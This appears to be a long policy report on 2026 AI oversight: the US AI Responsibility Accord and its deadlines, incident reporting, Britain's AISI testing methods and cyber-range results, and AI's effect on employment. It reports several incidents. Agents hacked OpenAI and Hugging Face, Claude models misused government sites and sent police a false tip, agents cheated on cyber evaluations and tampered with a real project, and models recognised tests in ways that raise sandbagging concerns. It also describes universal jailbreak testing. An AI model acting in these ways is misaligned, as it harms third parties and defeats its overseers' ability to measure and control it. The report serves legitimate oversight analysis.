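Several safety incidents then made the subject more urgent. OpenAI disclosed that in July its AI agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision, had hacked OpenAI itself and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies and governments to "pace the frontier", according to WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). He said Anthropic would place outside evaluators inside the company to report incidents and track its safety practices, whatever its competitors did. Altman replied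 that OpenAI would do the same.

According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, although some industry leaders asked for it in September. The Accord he signed keeps the industry's role in setting standards but does not include a regulator.

### Who signed

Six executives signed alongside Trump:

- Anthropic: Dario Amodei, chief executive
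- Google: Sundar Pichai, chief executive
- Meta: Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive
- Nvidia: Jensen Huang, chief executive
- OpenAI: Greg Brockman, president
- SpaceX: Elon Musk, chief executive, who signed for its AI business, xAI

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, although Microsoft lets CAISI test its models. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the text covers more companies than signed it, because it applies to companies "training and deploying frontier models". Few companies train such models, but many deploy them, and it is unclear whether any of those will follow the Accord.

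### The four layers

The signed text, which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes at length, commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and after release. The monitoring covers areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
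2. **An internal checking team.** Employees with the necessary authority confirm that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work.
4. **An independent board committee.** Directors receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external checkers, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

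If a model under test finds a route to the internet and logs in to another firm's server, the controls should detect and stop it. If they fail, the checking team should find out why and get the fault repaired. The auditor should then judge whether the repaired system would catch the next attempt. The board committee should hear about all of it, including anything managers would prefer to play down, because only directors can overrule a chief executive in this arrangement.

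The checking team and the auditor both have to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended", which means as the company intended. The external audit therefore examines the company's procedures, while CAISI's evaluations measure what a model can do. An auditor could truthfully report that every control works as designed while the model remains dangerous, because the company designed its controls badly or did not think of the danger. The Accord also allows either an "auditor or evaluator", and these may do quite different work. One company could comply by hiring a firm to review its records, and another by hiring specialists to attack its monitoring system.

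This is less than Anthropic and OpenAI had promised two weeks earlier. According to *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*, an opinion article by Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes, Amodei offered outsiders entry badges, computers and almost complete access to watch Anthropic's systems as they run. The Accord lets each company decide what access its auditor gets.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that they would take the steps whether or not the law required them. Crowell & Moring's lawyers read this as not going as far as supporting legislation now.

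### The deadlines agreed in December

The Accord had no dates. On 3 December, representatives of the six companies met the task force's three vice chairs and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The White House published the outcome on X that evening. CNA (2026) and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, describe what the companies agreed to.

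| What each company is to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a dated plan for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt a minimum set of standards that the controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| Convene the independent directors to check compliance (companies "will aim to" do this) | 31 January 2027 |

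Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's report that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". That seems right, since a promise with a date is easier to check than one without. But the dates cover only the start of the work. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline in the table before any audit was complete.

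The sequence is also awkward because each company hires its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. The auditor's advice may well improve the standards, but it would then be judging controls it had helped design. The board committee's first review is due the same day as the standards, so directors may have little to review beyond a plan.

"Minimum internal standards" could mean one set that all six companies share or a separate set that each company writes for itself. Only the board review has the softer wording "will aim to", so a company whose committee met late would not have broken its promise.

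### What the Accord leaves out

The Accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and spoke of "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. El Cronista found that, when Trump announced the task force, nothing the White House had released gave it a role in enforcing the pledge. None of the four layers commits a company to delay or withdraw a model, even if its own auditor reports that the controls have failed.

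Existing law might help enforce the Accord. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's vice chairs, has pointed to the laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive customers, might also have a case against a company that advertised its compliance with the Accord while ignoring it. That would enforce a safety promise only indirectly, and only after the company had broken it.

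The second gap is the lack of an audit standard. The Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. Financial auditors check company accounts against published accounting rules, so two competent auditors should reach similar conclusions. AI auditors have no equivalent rules that everyone accepts, so "passed its audit" could mean something different at each of the six companies, and customers could not compare them.

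The signers' regular meetings are supposed to produce such standards, but competitors who agree on how to develop their products risk violating antitrust law. Crowell & Moring's lawyers warn that this part of the Accord may raise antitrust concerns, and they note that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The companies therefore have a reason to keep any shared standard vague. If a regulator set the standard, the companies would not have to agree on one among themselves.

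The Accord also calls the auditor "independent" without defining the word, and each company hires its own. The Accord doesn't bar an auditor from selling the same company other services, holding its shares or depending on it for most of its income, and it doesn't require companies to change auditors periodically. Bank supervisors, who are government employees, face stricter limits. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, lets a lead examiner stay at one bank for at most five years, according to Hughes, who would shorten that to three years for AI. Some states have begun to pass laws on AI audits, including California, which signed measures in October that create a process for validating AI auditors.

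Finally, the companies do not have to publish anything their auditors find. Of the five commitments made in December, only the plan for technical controls includes an announcement. The auditor reports to the board committee, which reports to nobody outside the company. Publishing a full audit could be risky, since a detailed account of weak monitoring would help anyone who wanted to evade it, but a company could publish the auditor's conclusion and the number of serious faults without that risk.

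The silence is a serious weakness. WVIA reported that independent researchers recently found more incidents involving OpenAI's agents than the company had disclosed, and said the company had known about them.

OpenAI, one of the signers, had asked for more than this in June, when it called for a binding national framework with mandatory CAISI tests of the most powerful models before release, independent audits and whistleblower protection. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that the proposal probably reflected both real concern and commercial interest, because large, well-funded companies could absorb the cost of mandatory reviews more easily than their rivals.

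### How earlier promises fared

The Accord resembles the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from AI companies in July and September 2023. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all signed them. The companies promised internal and external security tests before release, and public reports on what their systems could and could not do. The Accord adds a board committee and a separate check on the controls, but it omits the public reporting.

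The promises that lasted best gave a government agency something specific to do. The testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 outlasted a change of president, and government staff were still testing Anthropic's models in June 2026.

Companies have found it easier to revise promises that they wrote and policed themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which uses numbered safety levels to tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous models. The company promised to define level 4 by the time it had a level 3 model. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept that promise. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed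 how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy does define the abilities that would trigger level 4. But the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the level, and the new policy did not include them in the same detail.

This was a partial retreat. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but in a marked-up document that few people would open. Obsolete could identify the retreat because the 2023 promise was public and precise. The Accord is also public, but it is not precise, so a similar retreat would be much harder to identify.

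In July 2025 two non-profit groups, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, also gave leading companies low ratings for how well they had identified and prepared for catastrophic risks. Anthropic came top in both, with a C+ from one and 35 out of 100 from the other, according to Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025). The ratings measured the quality of the companies' safety plans, so a company with a weak plan may still have kept every promise in it. But they suggest that letting each company decide what its controls are "intended" to do could lead to low standards.

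### Why officials call it "super intelligence"

On the day he signed the Accord, Trump signed an executive order on terminology, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability, but the administration applies "super intelligence", or SI, even to ordinary chatbots.

The order directs federal agencies to use the new term in correspondence, communications and non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. According to Crowell & Moring, it is not retroactive, so agencies need not rewrite old regulations or contracts. Officials had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft legislation that would define "super intelligence" in federal law. Until Congress passes such a definition, the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence stays in force. A new definition could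 change which systems federal AI laws cover, so the draft may matter more than the change of name. In a poll that Crowell & Moring cites, 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% "super intelligence".

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force on 4 October in a post on his social network, Truth Social. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies and used to chair the SEC. There are three vice chairs:

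- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce

Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group reports to Trump and Wiles. None of its four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, whose officials have the most experience testing AI models.

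The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Under the charter, its report must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The group will examine risks to financial services, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply. Clayton has said the task force will look at what existing law allows and what Congress could do. Trump also told it to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

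Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the Accord, while Michael is building a system through which AI companies will report incidents, according to The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The task force is also responsible for a study of AI and the workforce.

At the same meeting, the task force commissioned a separate report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel that advises the president on scientific questions. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists its three areas:

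- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and dual-use applications, meaning uses of AI that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends
- model control and accountability

These areas are broader than those in the June order on testing, which dealt only with hacking ability. "Model control" covers a danger that Lutnick had left off CAISI's list of priorities, and the summer's incidents probably explain its return.

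Participants in the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, The Next Web reported, citing Bloomberg and a White House account. The task force's report on risks may propose legislation, more voluntary standards or no action.

Officials have not made clear when the 120 days end. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if they are counted from Trump's announcement, or 12 February if they are counted, as Gold does, from the adoption of the charter. The companies' minimum standards are due on 31 January, so the task force will have between one and twelve days to see how those standards work before it has to advise the president, and it is unlikely to have a finished audit by then. The report goes to Trump and Wiles, and the public will see it only if the White House releases it.

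### Reporting breaches and rogue behaviour

The task force began dealing with incidents before it had a charter. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on outside systems, including some government websites. The models had exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they should not have, and bypassed restrictions on public data. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

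In one case, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, writing, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". According to the Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the police in the week of 9 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

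Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice what its models had done and up to about two more weeks to tell those affected. A reporting rule can shorten only the second delay. The first depends on how well a company monitors its own models, which the Accord's internal controls address.

The administration responded the same day, saying it was now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. The task force's leaders added that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Semafor's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

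"Requiring" may be too strong a word, because the task force has no known power to fine a company that stays silent. Its charter also proposes to examine whether the law should oblige AI laboratories to notify the government of breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards, which suggests that no general federal duty exists yet. Still, a company that relies on federal contracts, or remembers the export controls of June, has good reason to comply even without a statute.

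Michael's reporting system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. According to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, the first step is to review how companies report such events now, and the next is to recommend improvements within existing law. The system will need a definition of a reportable incident, a time limit and a rule on who else may see the reports. The definition should be narrow enough to spare officials thousands of trivial reports, but broad enough to clearly cover cases such as a false tip to the police. Several states already require companies to report the most serious incidents.

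### A model from financial supervision

Clayton expects AI oversight to develop as it did in finance, where the Federal Reserve and the SEC worked out models for managing risk in dialogue with the industry. Kupor gave more detail in a CNBC interview on 12 October, which MeriTalk reported. Independent auditors could report to company boards, while government officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. He said officials were "not just going to sit around and wait" for companies to say they had done their work.

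Kupor's statement goes further than the Accord, which does not have officials verify anything. The task force was still considering how the government could check companies' safety claims itself, and the December deadlines do not include a government check. CAISI's agreements cover tests of models, but to verify an audit, officials would also need to see the auditor's findings and the company's internal records.

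In banking, officials can demand such records. Hughes explains that the Federal Reserve and other regulators place teams of supervisors inside the banks they oversee. They meet staff, read internal documents and follow daily operations, and can force the bank to correct any weakness they find. The largest banks must also show each year that they could survive a severe recession. The Federal Reserve keeps the scenarios secret beforehand so that banks cannot rehearse. Hughes proposes a similar test for AI companies, which would have to show that their staff could override a system or shut it down in a situation they had not seen before. He wants Congress to create an agency to run these tests.

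The companies and the White House have so far adopted the parts of this banking model that a company can run by itself, namely controls, audits and a board committee. They have not adopted a supervisor with the right to enter a company and order corrections. In banking, those powers come from statutes, and the task force cannot create them.

Supervision has often failed in finance as well. Hughes concedes that bank supervisors have sometimes spotted dangers and done nothing, and have sometimes come under pressure from the banks they watched. Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role in AI but cannot replace public oversight. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, is more hopeful.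 He writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, though safety and public trust will require the government and others to take part.

The case for starting with the industry is that nobody yet knows how best to audit a frontier model. Rules written now could lock in poor tests, while companies and auditors can change their methods in weeks. Kupor also argues that slowing AI development in America would not stop America's adversaries from developing it. Neither argument counts against requiring audit results to be published or defining auditor independence, since both measures would slow development very little and would work with any test.

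Two House Democrats objected to the task force. Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as a public relations exercise, according to Hindustan Times.

Trahan's objection is harder to answer than Gottheimer's, because a later president could dissolve the task force as quickly as Trump ended Biden's reporting duty. The December deadlines partly answer Gottheimer, because they give the companies specific tasks with set dates. By 1 January 2027, outsiders should be able to see whether all six companies have announced a plan for technical controls, though they may not be able to tell how good the auditors are.

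## How does Britain test AI models without a law that compels access?

The White House Accord relies on companies and the auditors they hire to check AI models. In Britain, a government body, AISI, does some of this checking by testing frontier models, often before their public release. It has no legal power to demand access to them, so it depends on developers' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers, and AISI regained access after 17 days.

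### From one researcher to over a hundred

The British government founded AISI in November 2023, the same month that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to AISI (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had one AI researcher in June 2023, and the institute had more than 30 by May 2024. In an October 2026 speech, the AI minister said it had over a hundred technical experts (Narayan 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). AISI pays less than private companies, but Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. AISI also funds outside research through its Alignment Project, which supports work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. By February 2026 the project had £27 million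 from AISI and its partners.

The UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave the institute the job of building evidence for policymakers and left writing and enforcing rules to others.

In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). They told MPs that the new name better reflected what the team had always done, and that the institute did not deal with free speech or bias, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025). Its priorities were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI also kept working on loss of control, unlike CAISI after its own change of name. In spring 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for the abilities a model would need to copy itself and spread.

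AISI began in the science and technology department. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, split that department's work among other departments and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. This brought AISI closer to the centre of power, but because no statute established it, a later prime minister could move it again or shrink it just as easily.

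### Access by agreement

AISI concentrates on models that are likely to match or beat the best available. It has working arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and partnered with Microsoft in May 2026. According to a minister's answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AISI had tested over 30 models by October 2025, some before release and some after. The government told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of a handful of organisations to have Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

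In return, companies get skilled testers who attack their models and report what they find. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI's tests before release have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. Government testers can also draw on security knowledge that a company does not have, such as what hostile states are trying to build. A company can also point to the tests when someone questions its safeguards, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it objected to the American export controls.

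AISI has more access than ordinary customers and, like CAISI, can test models with their outer filters switched off. The best argument for keeping this access voluntary is that companies might resist giving it to an inspector who could fine them.

Under this voluntary system, outsiders can't see which companies cooperate. In January 2026, the government was asked whether AISI had received the latest models from four named companies. It replied that it gives no "running commentary" on testing. In 2024, according to Computer Weekly, MPs were worried by reports that AISI could not get some models before release.

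On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Politico's reporting, summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior US official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI also did not get the latest version of Mythos earlier in September, but it had Fable before that model's launch in June, which is hard to reconcile with the official's statement.

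The White House gave way in October after lobbying by Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, and AISI began testing the new generation of models. The episode showed that AISI needs both the company's cooperation and no objection from Washington to test an American developer's models.

### Four ways of testing a model

Whatever the method, tests set only a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model completes a task, testers know that it can do at least that much, a point made in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). A model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or more time.

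**Question sets.** Testers put hundreds of questions to a model and score the answers automatically. This is quick and lets them estimate statistically how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. But it measures knowledge, and a model that can describe a laboratory procedure may be little use to somebody trying to carry it out. Automatic scoring also produces errors, especially when a second AI model marks written answers. AISI has published a statistical method for checking how reliable such markers are.

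In agent tasks, testers give the model a goal, a computer and software tools, then leave it to work through many steps alone. For hacking, AISI often uses a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to break into. This kind of test is much closer to real use than a question set, but the score depends on how much computing the agent may use. AISI found that raising this limit changed the agent's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve and even how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving.

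In July 2026 AISI reported cheating by AI agents in all of its evaluations of cyber ability. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that AISI counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the task or breaks rules it has been given. A model that cheats may get credit for a skill it never used, so staff have to read records of what the agent did. A single run can be very long, so AISI has built software to help them.

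Experts test a model's safeguards by trying to make it do what its developer has trained it to refuse. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts against 22 anonymised models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or roughly one for every 29 attempts, and that every model failed at least once. Such tests can prove that a model has a weakness, but not that it is safe.

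Testers learn more from how long an attack takes than from whether it succeeds. AISI's staff look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method that gets round a model's safeguards across many requests. They have always found a way past the safeguards, but finding a general one now takes longer, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This is progress because it makes attacks harder for anyone with limited skill or patience. It may not last, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

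**Trials with novices** measure uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Usually, people with little training attempt a laboratory task, some with a model's help and some without, and testers compare the two groups. AISI's studies found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that models were more helpful than PhD-level experts when an experiment went wrong, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Models could also cut the time needed to design plasmids, loops of DNA that genetic engineers use, from weeks to days.

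A trial of this kind gives more direct evidence on the question ministers care about than any score does, but it is slow, and a better model may be released before it ends. Testers have to use safe stand-ins for dangerous work, so success shows that a model has lowered one barrier to making a weapon, but others may remain. Outsiders can check little because these were AISI's internal studies.

### What the cyber tests have found

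AISI's most influential results are about hacking. It tracks the length of the cyber tasks a model can finish on its own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

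Within days of the Mythos test, ministers used the finding in the UK government's April 2026 *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, which warned companies that AI abilities were doubling every four months. AISI was more careful, saying that its estimate came from a "narrow cyber suite" and that it was unclear whether the two newest models marked a new, faster trend.

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review its security. The range has separate corporate, management and research systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that monitors for attacks. Its designers did not plant a route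 in for attackers. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, was small and weakly defended.

Each model started on an attacking computer that was connected to the network but had no login. It had to recover the stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems, which would give it control of them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models devised experiments and built their own tools to a degree AISI had not seen on earlier ranges.

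Several things made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and one important Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The most awkward problem was a faulty router setting that let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. As a result, the range was less hardened than its designers had intended. But the models might have performed better with stronger tools, a larger budget or a human guide.

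Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that he also pointed out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Most of his advice was familiar, but he said organisations should now deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days.

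### When the model recognises the test, and when the test does harm

AISI also tests how models choose to behave. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's methods for testing whether a model follows its intended goals, such as whether it would sabotage research on AI safety. These tests are informative only if the model acts as it would elsewhere. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave well for that reason. On a test of ability, it might hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging.

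Keeping a test secret from the model is difficult. In April 2026 AISI ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. In October AISI reported that newer Claude models attacked outside targets less often in simulations than Mythos 5 had, but that their output more often mentioned being tested. Either better behaviour or better detection of tests would reduce the number of attacks, and the cause can't be determined from the scores alone.

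Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to generalize from test results to settings that weren't tested. This is even harder when several AI agents work together, because more things can vary from one run to the next.

Tests can also cause harm. In July 2026, during an AISI exercise with live internet access, AI agents went beyond their task and tried to tamper with a real software project, although AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no resulting real-world harm. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and redesigned its tests, and was ready to resume most of the paused tests by 1 October.

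Testers allow internet access because a human attacker would have it, so each of these restrictions makes a test a slightly worse guide to what an attacker could achieve with the model. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time, which seems right given how capable the models have become, but its future results may understate some of their abilities.

### Working with other governments

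AISI's closest partner has been CAISI. In April 2024, AISI and CAISI's predecessor agreed to test models jointly and to share research, access to models and staff. They jointly tested Anthropic and OpenAI models later that year, and Kimi K3 in July 2026. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. AISI still listed it as a partner on 12 October, shortly after the dispute over access, so their working relationship seems to have continued.

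A wider network of government testers, formed in 2024, consists of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). AISI has also made separate agreements with Australia and Germany. Several institutes run evaluations with Inspect, free software that AISI wrote, which makes it easier for one country to repeat another's test.

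Sharing methods does not give anyone access to models, however. Most members rely on developers' consent, as Britain does, although the European Union can demand access under its AI law.

### The bill that has not appeared

In January 2025 the British government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would shortly consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). On 30 June 2025 an MP asked whether ministers would require testing before release, and a minister replied on 8 July that the government "will bring forward AI legislation". By September 2026 neither Keir Starmer's government nor Burnham's had produced a bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

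Ministers have argued that existing regulators should govern most AI at the point of use, so a medical regulator, for example, would oversee a medical product. This is reasonable for most systems, but it does little about a frontier model that can hack networks before anyone has built a product with it.

On 12 October 2026 Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the government will explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, and to the wider rules protecting essential services such as hospitals. It will also consider how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI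 developers, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She added that a duty to report incidents might fall only on the operators of essential services, who would be the victims. AISI said the same day that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

Some MPs have called for stricter AI laws than ministers have. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill in September to ban artificial superintelligence, but it has no government backing, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law. In November the Commons business and science committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The committee found ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of a statutory power to access models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

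The committee does not want AISI to become the regulator. Under its plan, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new body would have the power to pause risky training, block a release or suspend a service. This separation might preserve some of the trust that persuades companies to give AISI models with the filters off, though companies would know that AISI's findings could reach the regulator.

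An access law would help most if a developer refused to cooperate while still wanting to sell in Britain. It would probably not have settled September's dispute. The US government could still use export controls to stop an American company from sharing a model, and the company would then have to choose between breaking American law and staying out of the British market.

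## How can a government tell whether AI is changing employment?

AI's effect on employment is the difference between how many people have jobs and how many would have had jobs without AI. A government can count the first number but has to guess the second. The guess is harder when firms cut back on hiring, because a decision not to advertise a post leaves no record, while a layoff usually leaves a notice, a final pay slip or a claim for unemployment benefit. Even so, the American studies published in 2026 agree that employers have hired fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI and that total employment has held up.

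### Extending an old trend

The simplest way to estimate what employment would have been without AI is to assume that past growth would have continued. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, did this in November 2026 with RAISE US, a non-profit that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. If white-collar employment had kept to its 2005 to 2019 growth path, the United States would now have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. It has about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

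The size of the gap depends heavily on the trend. The gap would disappear if, for reasons unrelated to AI, white-collar employment would have grown about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom as possible reasons. Employment counts, which don't depend on a trend, show that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. This shows that something has happened to office work in particular, but not what caused it.

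Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI's foundation support RAISE US, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'de yapay zeka kaynaklı istihdam kaybı rekor seviyeye ulaştı*. Their money gives RAISE US no obvious reason to exaggerate job losses from AI, although it runs retraining programmes and benefits if people think workers need them.

### Comparing exposed jobs with the rest

Governments can also compare workers in different occupations. If AI is eliminating jobs, employment should do worse in occupations where AI can do much of the work than in those where it can do little. Researchers sort occupations by exposure scores, such as those that Biden's Council of Economic Advisers based on Pew Research Center's *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* (2023). These scores don't distinguish workers whom AI helps from workers whom it replaces, so an accountant who now serves twice as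 many clients could have the same score as one whose firm no longer needs her.

In October 2026, Pew researchers compared occupations' exposure to AI with employment in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*. They scored the exposure of 480 occupations from 0 to 3.5. Truck drivers scored 0.49, bank tellers 1.64 and software developers 3.10. They then compared employment in 2017–19, before generative AI was widely available, with employment in 2023–26.

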